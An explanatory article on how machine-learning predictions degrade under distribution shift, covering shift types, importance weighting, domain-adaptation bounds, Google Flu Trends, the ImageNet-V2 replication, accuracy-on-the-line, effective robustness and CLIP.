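# How machine predictions hold up in conditions they were not trained or tested on

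## What a learned prediction assumes, and how novelty breaks it

A learned model is a rule for making predictions that a computer derives from past examples. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree well with the recorded outcomes. Spam filters, credit scores, some weather forecasts and the object detectors in driverless cars all work this way. Developers judge a model by its error rate on recorded cases not used in training, and that error rate is usually what a buyer or regulator sees. But the records come from particular places and years, and the model is used later and elsewhere. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the mix of situations behind the training data and the mix in which the model is used.

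### Fitting and scoring

A model predicts an outcome $y$ from inputs $x$. For a spam filter, $x$ is the text of a message and $y$ is whether the recipient regards it as spam. The *training distribution* $P(x,y)$ describes how often each combination of input and outcome occurs in the conditions that the data came from. To fit a model, an algorithm searches a class of candidate rules for the one with the smallest average error on the training examples. That average tends to understate the rule's error on new examples from the same distribution, because the algorithm chose the rule for its low error on the training examples, and a flexible enough model can memorise them. Developers therefore set some examples aside before fitting and compute the error on those.

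The held-out score is trustworthy because the rule $h$ is fixed before the held-out examples are used. Its mistakes on them therefore behave like tosses of a coin whose bias is the true error rate under $P$, written $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$. This lets us apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, however the model works internally. With $m$ held-out examples, the chance that the held-out error differs from $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With 10,000 examples, the two are within 1.4 percentage points of each other at 95% confidence.

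The bound does assume that the held-out examples are independent draws from $P$. If the model's later cases follow another distribution, $Q$, the held-out error still converges on $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$, and a million examples would narrow the margin to 0.14 points, but the model's expected error on the later cases is $\mathrm{err}_Q(h)$. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold from one domain to another, so the usual error guarantee does not hold either. A random split hides this problem because shuffling the records before dividing them makes the two parts alike.

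### Covariate, label and concept shift

Any joint distribution of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$ can be written as $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(y\mid x)$ is how probable each outcome is given that input. It can also be written as $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$. The usual names for kinds of shift depend on which factor changes.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change in frequency while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Suppose an estate agent's model predicts sale prices from size, age and street, and its training records are mostly of small city flats. If the agency opens a suburban branch, most of the inputs will be large houses, but any given home would still sell for the same price as before. The model may still predict badly because it had few houses to learn from.

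*Label shift* means that the outcomes change in frequency while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. For example, flu may be more common in January than in October but cause the same fevers in both months. Suppose 80% of flu patients have a high fever and 10% of other patients do. If 5% of a doctor's patients have flu, Bayes' rule gives a patient with a high fever a 30% chance of having it. If 30% of them have flu, the chance is 77%. So label shift changes $P(y\mid x)$ too, but the only new information needed to calculate the change is the new frequency of the disease.

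In *concept shift*, the same input leads to a different outcome, or the probability of an outcome given that input changes. For example, a commuter learns that leaving at eight on a Monday means a fifty-minute drive, but then a bypass opens and the drive takes thirty. Counting how many people leave at eight would not have revealed this change.

Real shifts usually combine more than one kind of change. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a commentary on methods, describes a large American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. The model used 368 features of each customer, and its training data covered people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the retailer launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, when no earlier offer had gone beyond 20% off. The customers who joined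 after the launch were visibly different from earlier ones, which is covariate shift. The effect of one strong predictor also reversed, because large discounts offered by email had been associated with customers leaving and were now associated with them staying.

The commentary measures the decline by the probability that the model ranks a random leaver above a random stayer. For a neural network this fell from 0.729 to 0.676, and a model built from decision trees lost about as much. Guessing scores 0.5, so the neural network lost nearly a quarter of its advantage over guessing, though the commentary describes the fall as a 7% drop. The retailer could not have caught the problem with a better test when it developed the model in September 2013, because no customer from after the promotion had a full year's record yet.

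### A variable that nobody recorded

Concept shift can look as if the world had changed its laws. Often the explanation is duller: something that affects the outcome was missing from the inputs all along, and it has become more common or less. Call this unmodelled variable $u$. A model that has only $x$ to go on learns an average over the values of $u$,

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_u P(y\mid x,u)\,P(u\mid x),$$

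and the weights in that average are the frequencies of $u$ in the training data.

Take a parcel firm that predicts late deliveries from distance, weight and weekday. For a certain kind of parcel, the probability of lateness is 0.1 on an ordinary day and 0.9 when the depot is short of drivers, and nobody records the staffing. If shortages affect 10% of the training cases, the correct prediction is

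$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18.$$

Nobody who knows only $x$ can do better than that. The following year shortages affect 60% of cases, and the correct prediction becomes

$$0.4\times0.1+0.6\times0.9=0.58.$$

The model still outputs 0.18. Parcels and depots work as they did before, so both values of $P(y\mid x,u)$ are the same, and only $P(u\mid x)$ has changed.

More records from the old conditions would not expose the error. A million of them would put the estimate within a tenth of a percentage point of 0.18, and it would match the held-out cases, which have the same 10% of shortages. Recording the staffing would help, because once $u$ is among the inputs, the change from 10% to 60% is only covariate shift, and the model needs just the two stable numbers, 0.1 and 0.9. Even then, the old records must contain enough short-staffed days to estimate the 0.9. If they contain none, no fitting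 method can estimate it.

### Reweighting the old data

Where only the frequencies of the inputs have changed, a repair exists that needs no new outcomes. One can write the error under $Q$ as an average over $P$ in which each case carries a weight:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\,\ell(h(x),y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single case. Under covariate shift the factor $P(y\mid x)$ cancels out of the ratio, which leaves $w(x)=Q(x)/P(x)$. This is *importance weighting*. Each old example counts in proportion to how much commoner its kind has become, and to estimate the weights one needs only inputs from the new conditions.

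If the estate agent's records are 90% flats and 10% houses, and the new branch handles 40% flats and 60% houses, each flat gets a weight of 0.44 and each house a weight of 6. Say the model misprices 5% of flats and 20% of houses. Its ordinary held-out error is 6.5%, but its weighted error is 14%, which is what the branch should expect. One can also refit the model with the same weights. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted houses dominate the average. A thousand old records give about as much precision as 265 equally weighted ones.

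The method depends on two conditions, which Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, give as the definition of the special case where correcting a biased sample makes sense. The new inputs must all be of kinds that occur under $P$, and the relation between input and outcome must be the same under $P$ and $Q$. If the agency takes on a houseboat, it breaks the first condition. The ratio's denominator is then zero, and there is no old example to reweight. The parcel firm breaks the second condition. Its distances, parcel weights and weekdays are distributed exactly as before, so every ratio equals 1 and the reweighted prediction is still 0.18.

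### A bound on the error in new conditions

How large can the error under $Q$ get? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave an answer for yes-or-no predictions. Take a class $\mathcal H$ of candidate rules and $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each of $P$ and $Q$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every rule $h$ in the class,

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\le \mathrm{err}_P(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda.$$

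The term $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$ is the familiar error under the training distribution, which a held-out test estimates.

The quantity $\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ measures how much the inputs differ between $P$ and $Q$, as judged by the rules in $\mathcal H$. Any two of these rules disagree with some frequency under $P$ and some frequency under $Q$. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two frequencies over all pairs of rules, and the hat marks an estimate from samples. Ben-David and colleagues compute divergences of this kind by labelling the old inputs 0 and the new ones 1 and training a classifier to tell them apart. The divergence is near zero if the classifier does no better than chance, and reaches 2 if it separates them perfectly. At 2 the bound is useless, because it allows an error rate of 100%.

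The square root term accounts for the sampling error in that estimate. It shrinks as $m'$ grows and rises with $v$, the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible combination.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $\mathrm{err}_P(h)+\mathrm{err}_Q(h)$ that any rule in the class achieves. It is small when one rule can predict well under both sets of conditions. Estimating it requires labelled cases from $Q$, because it includes an error under $Q$. The other three terms can be estimated using only labels from $P$ and unlabelled inputs.

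To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule that attains $\lambda$. Under $Q$, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the frequency with which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. That frequency exceeds the frequency under $P$ by at most half the divergence. Under $P$, the two rules disagree at most as often as the sum of their errors. The error of $h$ under $Q$ is therefore at most $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$ plus half the divergence plus $\lambda$, which is the sum of the errors of $h^*$ under $P$ and $Q$.

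The parcel firm's case is a problem for anyone who hopes to manage without new labels. Suppose the model must answer "late" or "on time". In the old conditions "on time" is the better answer and is wrong 18% of the time, but in the new conditions it is wrong 58% of the time. "Late" would be wrong 82% and 42% of the time, so "on time" is also the best joint rule, with a combined error of $\lambda=0.76$. The inputs have not changed, so the divergence is zero. Leaving sampling error aside, the bound is 0.94, well above the true error of 0.58, yet the two terms the firm could measure beforehand, the old error and the divergence, both look excellent.

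The bound is an upper limit on error, often a loose one, so a high value does not prove that a model will fail. It does make an assumption explicit, which is that $\lambda$ is small. Ben-David and colleagues expect this to hold in the tasks they care about, such as sorting product reviews into favourable and unfavourable, because most words keep their meaning from one kind of text to another. That is a claim about language, and it needs its own evidence. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that bringing the two samples closer together can be insufficient when no rule achieves low error on both.

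Even a few labelled cases from $Q$ help, because a model can be trained and tested on them. Ben-David and colleagues let the algorithm minimise a mixture of $\alpha$ times the error on cases from $Q$ and $1-\alpha$ times the error on old cases. This mixture differs from the true error under $Q$ by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda)$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the old conditions matter less but makes the result depend more on a small, noisy sample. Labels also allow researchers to measure a model's *in-distribution accuracy*, which is its accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data, and its *out-of-distribution accuracy*, which is its accuracy on data of a different kind. A model has *effective robustness* if its out-of-distribution accuracy is higher than expected from its in-distribution accuracy.

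### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to use searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors made by patients with flu-like symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes that share based on reports from a network of practices, but one to two weeks late.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, counted 50 million common queries week by week and tested how well each one on its own tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions. They added up the best 45 to get the flu-related share of all searches. The final model was a straight line relating the log-odds of that share to the log-odds of a flu-like visit, with a single coefficient for the whole country. They fitted it to 1,152 points, 128 weeks in each region. On 42 later, held-out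 weeks, the estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. They also ran preliminary versions live through the winter of 2007–08 and sent the results to the CDC every week.

That is a thorough evaluation by ordinary standards, but every week in the fit came from a flu season, since the CDC supplied no figures for the rest of the year. Another warning sign was that the top 100 queries included searches about high school basketball, whose season happens to coincide with that of flu. Such a query is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no stable connection with it. With 50 million candidates and so few weeks to match, some were bound to fit by luck. The final 45 queries all concerned illness, but even a query about bronchitis can fit largely because people search for it in the same season.

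Ginsberg and colleagues warned that in a pandemic, worried healthy people might also search for flu information and inflate the model's estimates. But when a new strain of H1N1 influenza reached the United States in spring 2009, the model's estimates were too low.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a joint evaluation by Google and the CDC, found that the original model's estimates had a correlation of 0.29 with surveillance data during the first wave, from March to August. Queries about complications of flu, such as a common misspelling of "pneumonia", had made up 42% of the model's search volume. During the wave, people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than expected for the amount of illness. The virus was also spreading in spring and summer, when ill people may use different search terms, and there is some evidence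 that they went to the doctor more readily than usual. Each of these changes affects how many doctor visits correspond to a given volume of searches, which is concept shift.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, followed the service over ten flu seasons. Their figures for the peak week of three outbreaks, as a percentage of all visits, are these:

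| Outbreak | Area | CDC surveillance | Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | United States | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Spring 2009 | Mid-Atlantic states | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Autumn 2009, after a refit | United States | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Autumn 2009, after a refit | Mid-Atlantic states | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| Winter 2012–13 | United States | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| Winter 2012–13 | Mid-Atlantic states | 5.7 | 13.0 |

In the spring 2009 wave, the original model picked up about 3% of the national illness above the seasonal baseline. Its estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in the national figures during the years used to fit it and 64% afterwards. In the Mid-Atlantic states, that share fell from 79% to 27%.

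Correlation is a poor measure of this sort of failure, because one series can rise and fall in step with another at a fraction of its level. A health department planning hospital beds needs to know the level. For the spring wave, Cook and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29, while Olson and colleagues found that the national estimates explained 91% of the variation. The two studies covered slightly different periods, and Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense press coverage, which may account for much of the gap. Both teams agree that the estimates were too low.

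Google refitted the model in September 2009 with data from the pandemic's first months. The new version used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old list, and relied far more on queries about symptoms than on those about complications. Its correlation of 0.945 with the first wave is weak evidence of predictive accuracy, because that wave was in its training data. The autumn wave was a better test, and the model did well in it nationally. But in the winter of 2012–13, it estimated excess illness at 2.68 times the surveillance figure and, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, placed the peak three weeks late.

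People search for flu because they are ill, because their child is, because they have a cold and wonder if it is flu, or because flu is in the news. Flu Trends had only the total number of searches, not the reasons for them, so the mix of motives corresponds to $u$. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, attributes the overestimates to news coverage and illnesses with similar symptoms. Coverage in a single winter cannot fully explain them, because the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google also changed its search page, where it began suggesting further search terms in 2011 and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms in 2012. Such suggestions can raise the count of flu-related searches without anyone falling ill. It is hard to tell how much each cause contributed because Google never disclosed the queries in the model, as Olson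 and colleagues complain.

Google recalibrated once more for the 2013–14 season and stopped publishing estimates in 2015. By then it was clear that projecting forward the CDC's own figures, which were two or three weeks old, gave smaller errors than Flu Trends, and that combining the two gave smaller errors than either alone. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) built on that idea. ARGO combines the CDC's recent figures with search terms whose weights it keeps re-estimating. With the CDC's figures in the model, few search terms improved the estimates further. ARGO kept 14 of 100 candidate terms in an average week, compared with the 45 used in the original Flu Trends.

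This recalibration is a form of Ben-David and colleagues' remedy, since the CDC's reports are labelled cases from $Q$ that arrive a week or two late. It works for gradual change, but a sudden change in behaviour at the start of an outbreak can still cause harmful errors for up to two weeks before the reports arrive. For the online retailer, whose labels took a year, the delay would have been far longer.

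### The broken leg, and three kinds of evidence

The American psychologist Paul Meehl approached the same difficulty by looking at human experts. His 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, compared clinicians' judgement with formulas that combine a few recorded facts. In all of the roughly twenty studies available at the time, the formula did at least as well as the clinician. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, by which time there were 136 studies and no more than 5% favoured the clinician.

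Meehl nevertheless described a case in which the expert ought to overrule the formula. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The broken leg is a $u$ that the formula lacks, anyone can verify it, and it nearly determines the outcome. Meehl cautioned that clinicians rarely have information this clear, and that when they override a formula on weaker grounds they usually make the prediction worse. The example is compatible with his caution. If one filmgoer in a thousand has a broken leg, a formula that ignores legs loses almost no accuracy on average, though it would lose noticeably more at a ski resort, where broken legs are more common.

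Whether anyone discovers the omission before it matters depends on how they test the model. A held-out test draws on the old records, so it contains broken legs at the old rate, which may be zero. External validation tests the finished model on data from a place or period not used to build it. That is harder to pass, but Flu Trends passed such a test in the winter of 2007–08, which was new to the model but otherwise ordinary.

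The organisers of an *exercise*, a planned rehearsal that may be simulated or live, choose which situations to include and how often each occurs. They can include as many broken-leg cases as they like and so cover situations missing from the records, but only those they think of. In actual use, nobody sets how often each situation occurs, and the people involved may change what they do, as Google's users and engineers did. *Predictive validity* is how well results in a test or an exercise forecast results in actual use, and establishing it requires recording both and comparing them.

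## Collecting the ImageNet test set a second time

Collecting a test set again by the original method produces a much milder shift than the new virus and redesigned search page in the Google Flu Trends case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image classifiers. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the new test sets.

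The benchmark version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 test images, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "payphone" or "rocking chair". Its makers gathered candidates from image searches and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out those that showed the right object. Recht and colleagues downloaded new candidates from the photo site Flickr, with upload dates similar to those of the original images, and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in the same format, a grid of 48 images for one class. The share of workers who pick an image is its *selection frequency*. The team mixed some of the original test images into the grids, then drew ten new images per class with selection frequencies that matched those of the originals. These 10,000 new images make up ImageNet-V2. For CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten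 classes, two of the team did the job of the original student labellers and chose 2,000 new images from the same source.

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
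| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. When an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's top five guesses, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had scored 89% on the original images, so the drop is equivalent to about five years of progress.

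With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point, so bad luck cannot account for this. A more worrying possibility was that the old scores had been too good. The guarantee for a held-out score requires developers to fix the model before they use the held-out examples, and researchers had been tuning their models against the same test images for years. If that had inflated the scores, the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. On the whole they lost slightly less. A straight line fits the ImageNet results well, in percentage points:

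$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2.$$

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original ImageNet test set came with an average gain of 1.11 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.69 points. Recht and colleagues concede that this check would not detect inflation in the original scores if it were the same for every model.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* attributes the drop to the new images being slightly harder. To test this, the researchers built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates and removed wrong labels from all three by hand. On ImageNet-V2, whose average selection frequency was 0.73, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original images. When they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7 for every image, the average rose to 0.85 and the drop shrank to 3.2 points. With the ten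 most frequently selected images per class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. Choosing different correctly labelled images from the same pool therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks since AlexNet in 2012. People seem less sensitive to such choices, since human accuracy in a small experiment on CIFAR-10 was about the same on the old and new images.

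### Noisy votes

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below that of ImageNet-V2, so by that measure the new images should have been no harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced the discrepancy to noise in the votes.

Recht and colleagues had about ten votes per image. If seven of ten workers pick an image, perhaps 70% of all workers would, or the image might be poorer and its score too high by chance. Such overestimates are common in an unfiltered Flickr pool because it contains many poor images. The original ImageNet images had already passed one selection, so among them a score of seven is more often an underestimate. Matching on votes therefore tends to pair a worse new image with a better old one. In a simplified model with illustrative settings, Engstrom and colleagues show that if $n$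 workers see each image, the new set is in effect a mixture in which a share $n/(n+4)$ has the intended selection frequencies and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. The effectively unfiltered share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image in both sets to 40 new workers. The old images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, which reversed the original comparison. To estimate how much this mattered, they used importance weighting to match the new images' selection frequencies to those of the old. Without a correction for noise in the 40 votes, this cut the average loss from 11.7 points to 5.7. With the correction, the loss fell to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The original data are consistent with this: when they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the loss grew from 12 points to 14.

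About 8 of the 12 points of lost accuracy came from harder images that were included by accident. I don't think this excuses the classifiers, because the harder images were correctly labeled and the models got them wrong.

The correction matters more for the argument about tuning, because it lowers the slope of the line from about 1.1 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Newer models therefore no longer have a demonstrable advantage on new images, though they have no disadvantage either. The remaining 3.6 points could reflect other differences between the images, excessive tuning, or variation in how strict individual workers are, which the correction does not account for.

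### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line relationship also held under other distribution shifts, although its slope was disputed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For each shift, they tested every model on held-out data from the training distribution $P$ and on data from another distribution $Q$. They plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and its out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical axis.

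Both axes use a *probit scale*, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. The scale stretches the region near 100%, which brings the points closer to a straight line. In the table below, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for. The satellite and wildlife images come from the WILDS benchmark.

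| Training data | New test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another re-collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–13 | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

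Training CIFAR-10 models for longer, with different settings or on more data of the same kind moved them along the line but not off it. Even models trained on 1% of the data stayed on it.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each classifier has a skill $s$ and labels an image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Averaging over the images gives an accuracy of

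$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

If two test sets have difficulties $(\mu_P,\sigma_P)$ and $(\mu_Q,\sigma_Q)$, one can eliminate $s$ and obtain

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2+1}{\sigma_Q^2+1}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+\frac{\mu_P-\mu_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+1}}.$$

Suppose image difficulty is equally spread out in both test sets, but the new images are hard enough to lower every classifier's probit score by 0.37. A classifier with 50% accuracy would then drop to 36%, one with 80% to 68%, and one with 95% to 90%. The better classifiers lose fewer percentage points, although the probit shift is the same for all. This theoretical model relies on the strong assumption that the same images are hard for every classifier, and Recht and colleagues present it only as an illustration.

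Miller and colleagues prove a related result for two classes whose inputs form round clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the centres by $a$ and the spread by $c$, and also moves the centres a distance $b$ in a random direction. For a linear classifier that does not depend on that direction, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)-\frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)\right|\le\frac{b}{c\,\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

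The right-hand side approaches zero as $d$ grows, because in many dimensions a random direction almost certainly has little effect on any given classifier. The proof fails if the training data contain information about the direction of the shift, or if an adversary chooses the direction after seeing the classifier.

Ben-David and colleagues' bound limits how far accuracy can fall, but permits any pattern within that limit. When models' accuracies on $Q$ and in distribution lie close to a line, they support much more definite advice, which is to choose the model with the best in-distribution accuracy, because its architecture and training settings add almost nothing to the forecast. But fitting the line requires labeled cases from $Q$, and the line is a poor guide to the order of models with similar accuracy. It can fit ImageNet models from 21% to 83% accuracy very well even when the models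 ranked first and fourth change places, as PNASNet and NASNet roughly did.

### Effective robustness

The line also provides a baseline for judging methods that claim to make models robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)),$$

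where $\beta$ gives the out-of-distribution accuracy that the line, fitted to standard models, predicts from a model's in-distribution accuracy. If a model scores 80% in distribution, the line predicts 68% on $Q$ and the model scores 72%, its effective robustness is 4 points. Without the baseline, a method that merely improves accuracy everywhere would look like a method for robustness.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used a technique meant to make them robust, such as training on distorted images or on *adversarial examples*, images with small changes calculated to cause errors. These techniques often helped against artificial distortions of the same general sort, but gave little or no effective robustness on test sets of unmodified photographs from new sources. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data. One trained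 on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5, and one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection gained 1.1. More data was not enough by itself, since another model trained on the same Google collection fell 0.23 points below the line.

A training method can also give a model a positive $\rho$ while making it worse. On a test that takes the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet for one common architecture, ResNet-50, adversarial training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points compared with the same model without it. The models were above the line because their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this second difference, which they call *relative robustness*, and say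 that a useful method should improve both.

Some later work defines effective robustness differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) divides out-of-distribution accuracy by in-distribution accuracy. In the earlier example of a uniform shift, the model that falls from 80% to 68% has a ratio of 0.85 and the one that falls from 95% to 90% has a ratio of 0.95, although both are exactly on the line and have a $\rho$ of zero. The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. In Ponnock's experiments with small image classifiers, the ratio rose steadily with longer training, while robustness relative to a fitted line fell. Ponnock reports both results and makes the main comparisons between models of nearly equal in-distribution accuracy, where the two definitions rank models the same way.

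### Why CLIP was above the line

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web to match images with their captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each possible label. Its accuracy fell by about 6 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet models lost 12. It did similarly well on sketches and on household objects in unusual positions, and no earlier technique had produced gains of that size.

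CLIP differed from its predecessors in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) separated five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of data, the kind of data, the use of language in training, the use of language in classification, and the training objective. Previous experiments had already suggested that the amount of data was not the cause, since training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without moving a model off the line.

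To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained some models on the images with this text, as CLIP does, and others on the same images with class labels. The models trained with text stayed roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet models. They also removed language almost entirely from training on 15 million captioned Flickr images. A model learned first from the images alone, and then from class labels that a simple search had found in the captions. It performed about as well as a model trained in the style of CLIP on the same collection. Only a change in the training images produced large gains in effective robustness, so Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's diverse data explain nearly all of its advantage. Captions helped indirectly by making it possible to train on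 varied images without anyone assigning a class to each.

The controlled comparison used small models, the best of which reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the conclusion for full-sized CLIP is partly an extrapolation. A sketch of a dog is out of distribution for a model trained on ImageNet photographs, but a large sample of the web probably contains many such sketches. Some of CLIP's gain may therefore come from having such conditions in its training data, which helps only with conditions that the web covers. Further training can also reduce the gain. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness declined almost continuously as researchers trained such models further on a specific task.

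### When the line breaks or slopes down

Miller and colleagues found some shifts where a line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data was not useful. In one, models had to detect tumours in microscope images of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor linear fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, the $R^2$ rose to 0.93, in line with their theory.

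The line can also slope downwards. Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, and the animal's shape gives the right answer 85% of the time in any setting. The background, pasture or sand, gives the right answer in 95% of the training photographs. Models classify a share $w$ of photographs by background and the rest by shape, and $w$ differs between models. Their in-distribution accuracy is $0.85+0.10w$. In zoos, where the background gives the right answer half the time, their accuracy is $0.85-0.35w$. For every point that models gain in distribution, they lose 3.5 points in zoos, so a developer who picks the model with the best held-out score gets the one that performs worst in zoos.

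Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found inverse relationships between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance in several real datasets, not only in theoretical worst cases. They point out that researchers commonly use in-distribution accuracy to decide which models to keep, even in studies of robustness. Where the relationship is inverse, this discards the models that perform best out of distribution. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines noisy data as a cause of poor out-of-distribution generalisation.

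The same example casts doubt on benchmarks with an upward line. If unfamiliar farms and deserts replace the zoos, and the background there is right 90% of the time, accuracy is $0.85+0.05w$. The line then slopes upwards, and the model that uses only the background comes first. An upward line is therefore compatible with complete reliance on a shortcut, provided that the shortcut still mostly works in the new test data. This objection applies to ImageNet-V2, because its images come from the same site and period as the originals and probably share many of their incidental regularities. To test for a shortcut, researchers need data in which its connection with the label is broken, and they have to suspect the shortcut before they can collect such data.

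### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital or a car maker often has plenty of inputs from the new conditions but no labels. Several methods are designed to estimate accuracy on these inputs without labels for them. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. If the model is right on 80% of labelled validation cases, the threshold is set so that its confidence exceeds it on 80% of all the validation cases. If only 70% of the new cases exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 70%. A simpler variant compares average confidence on the validation cases and the new cases.

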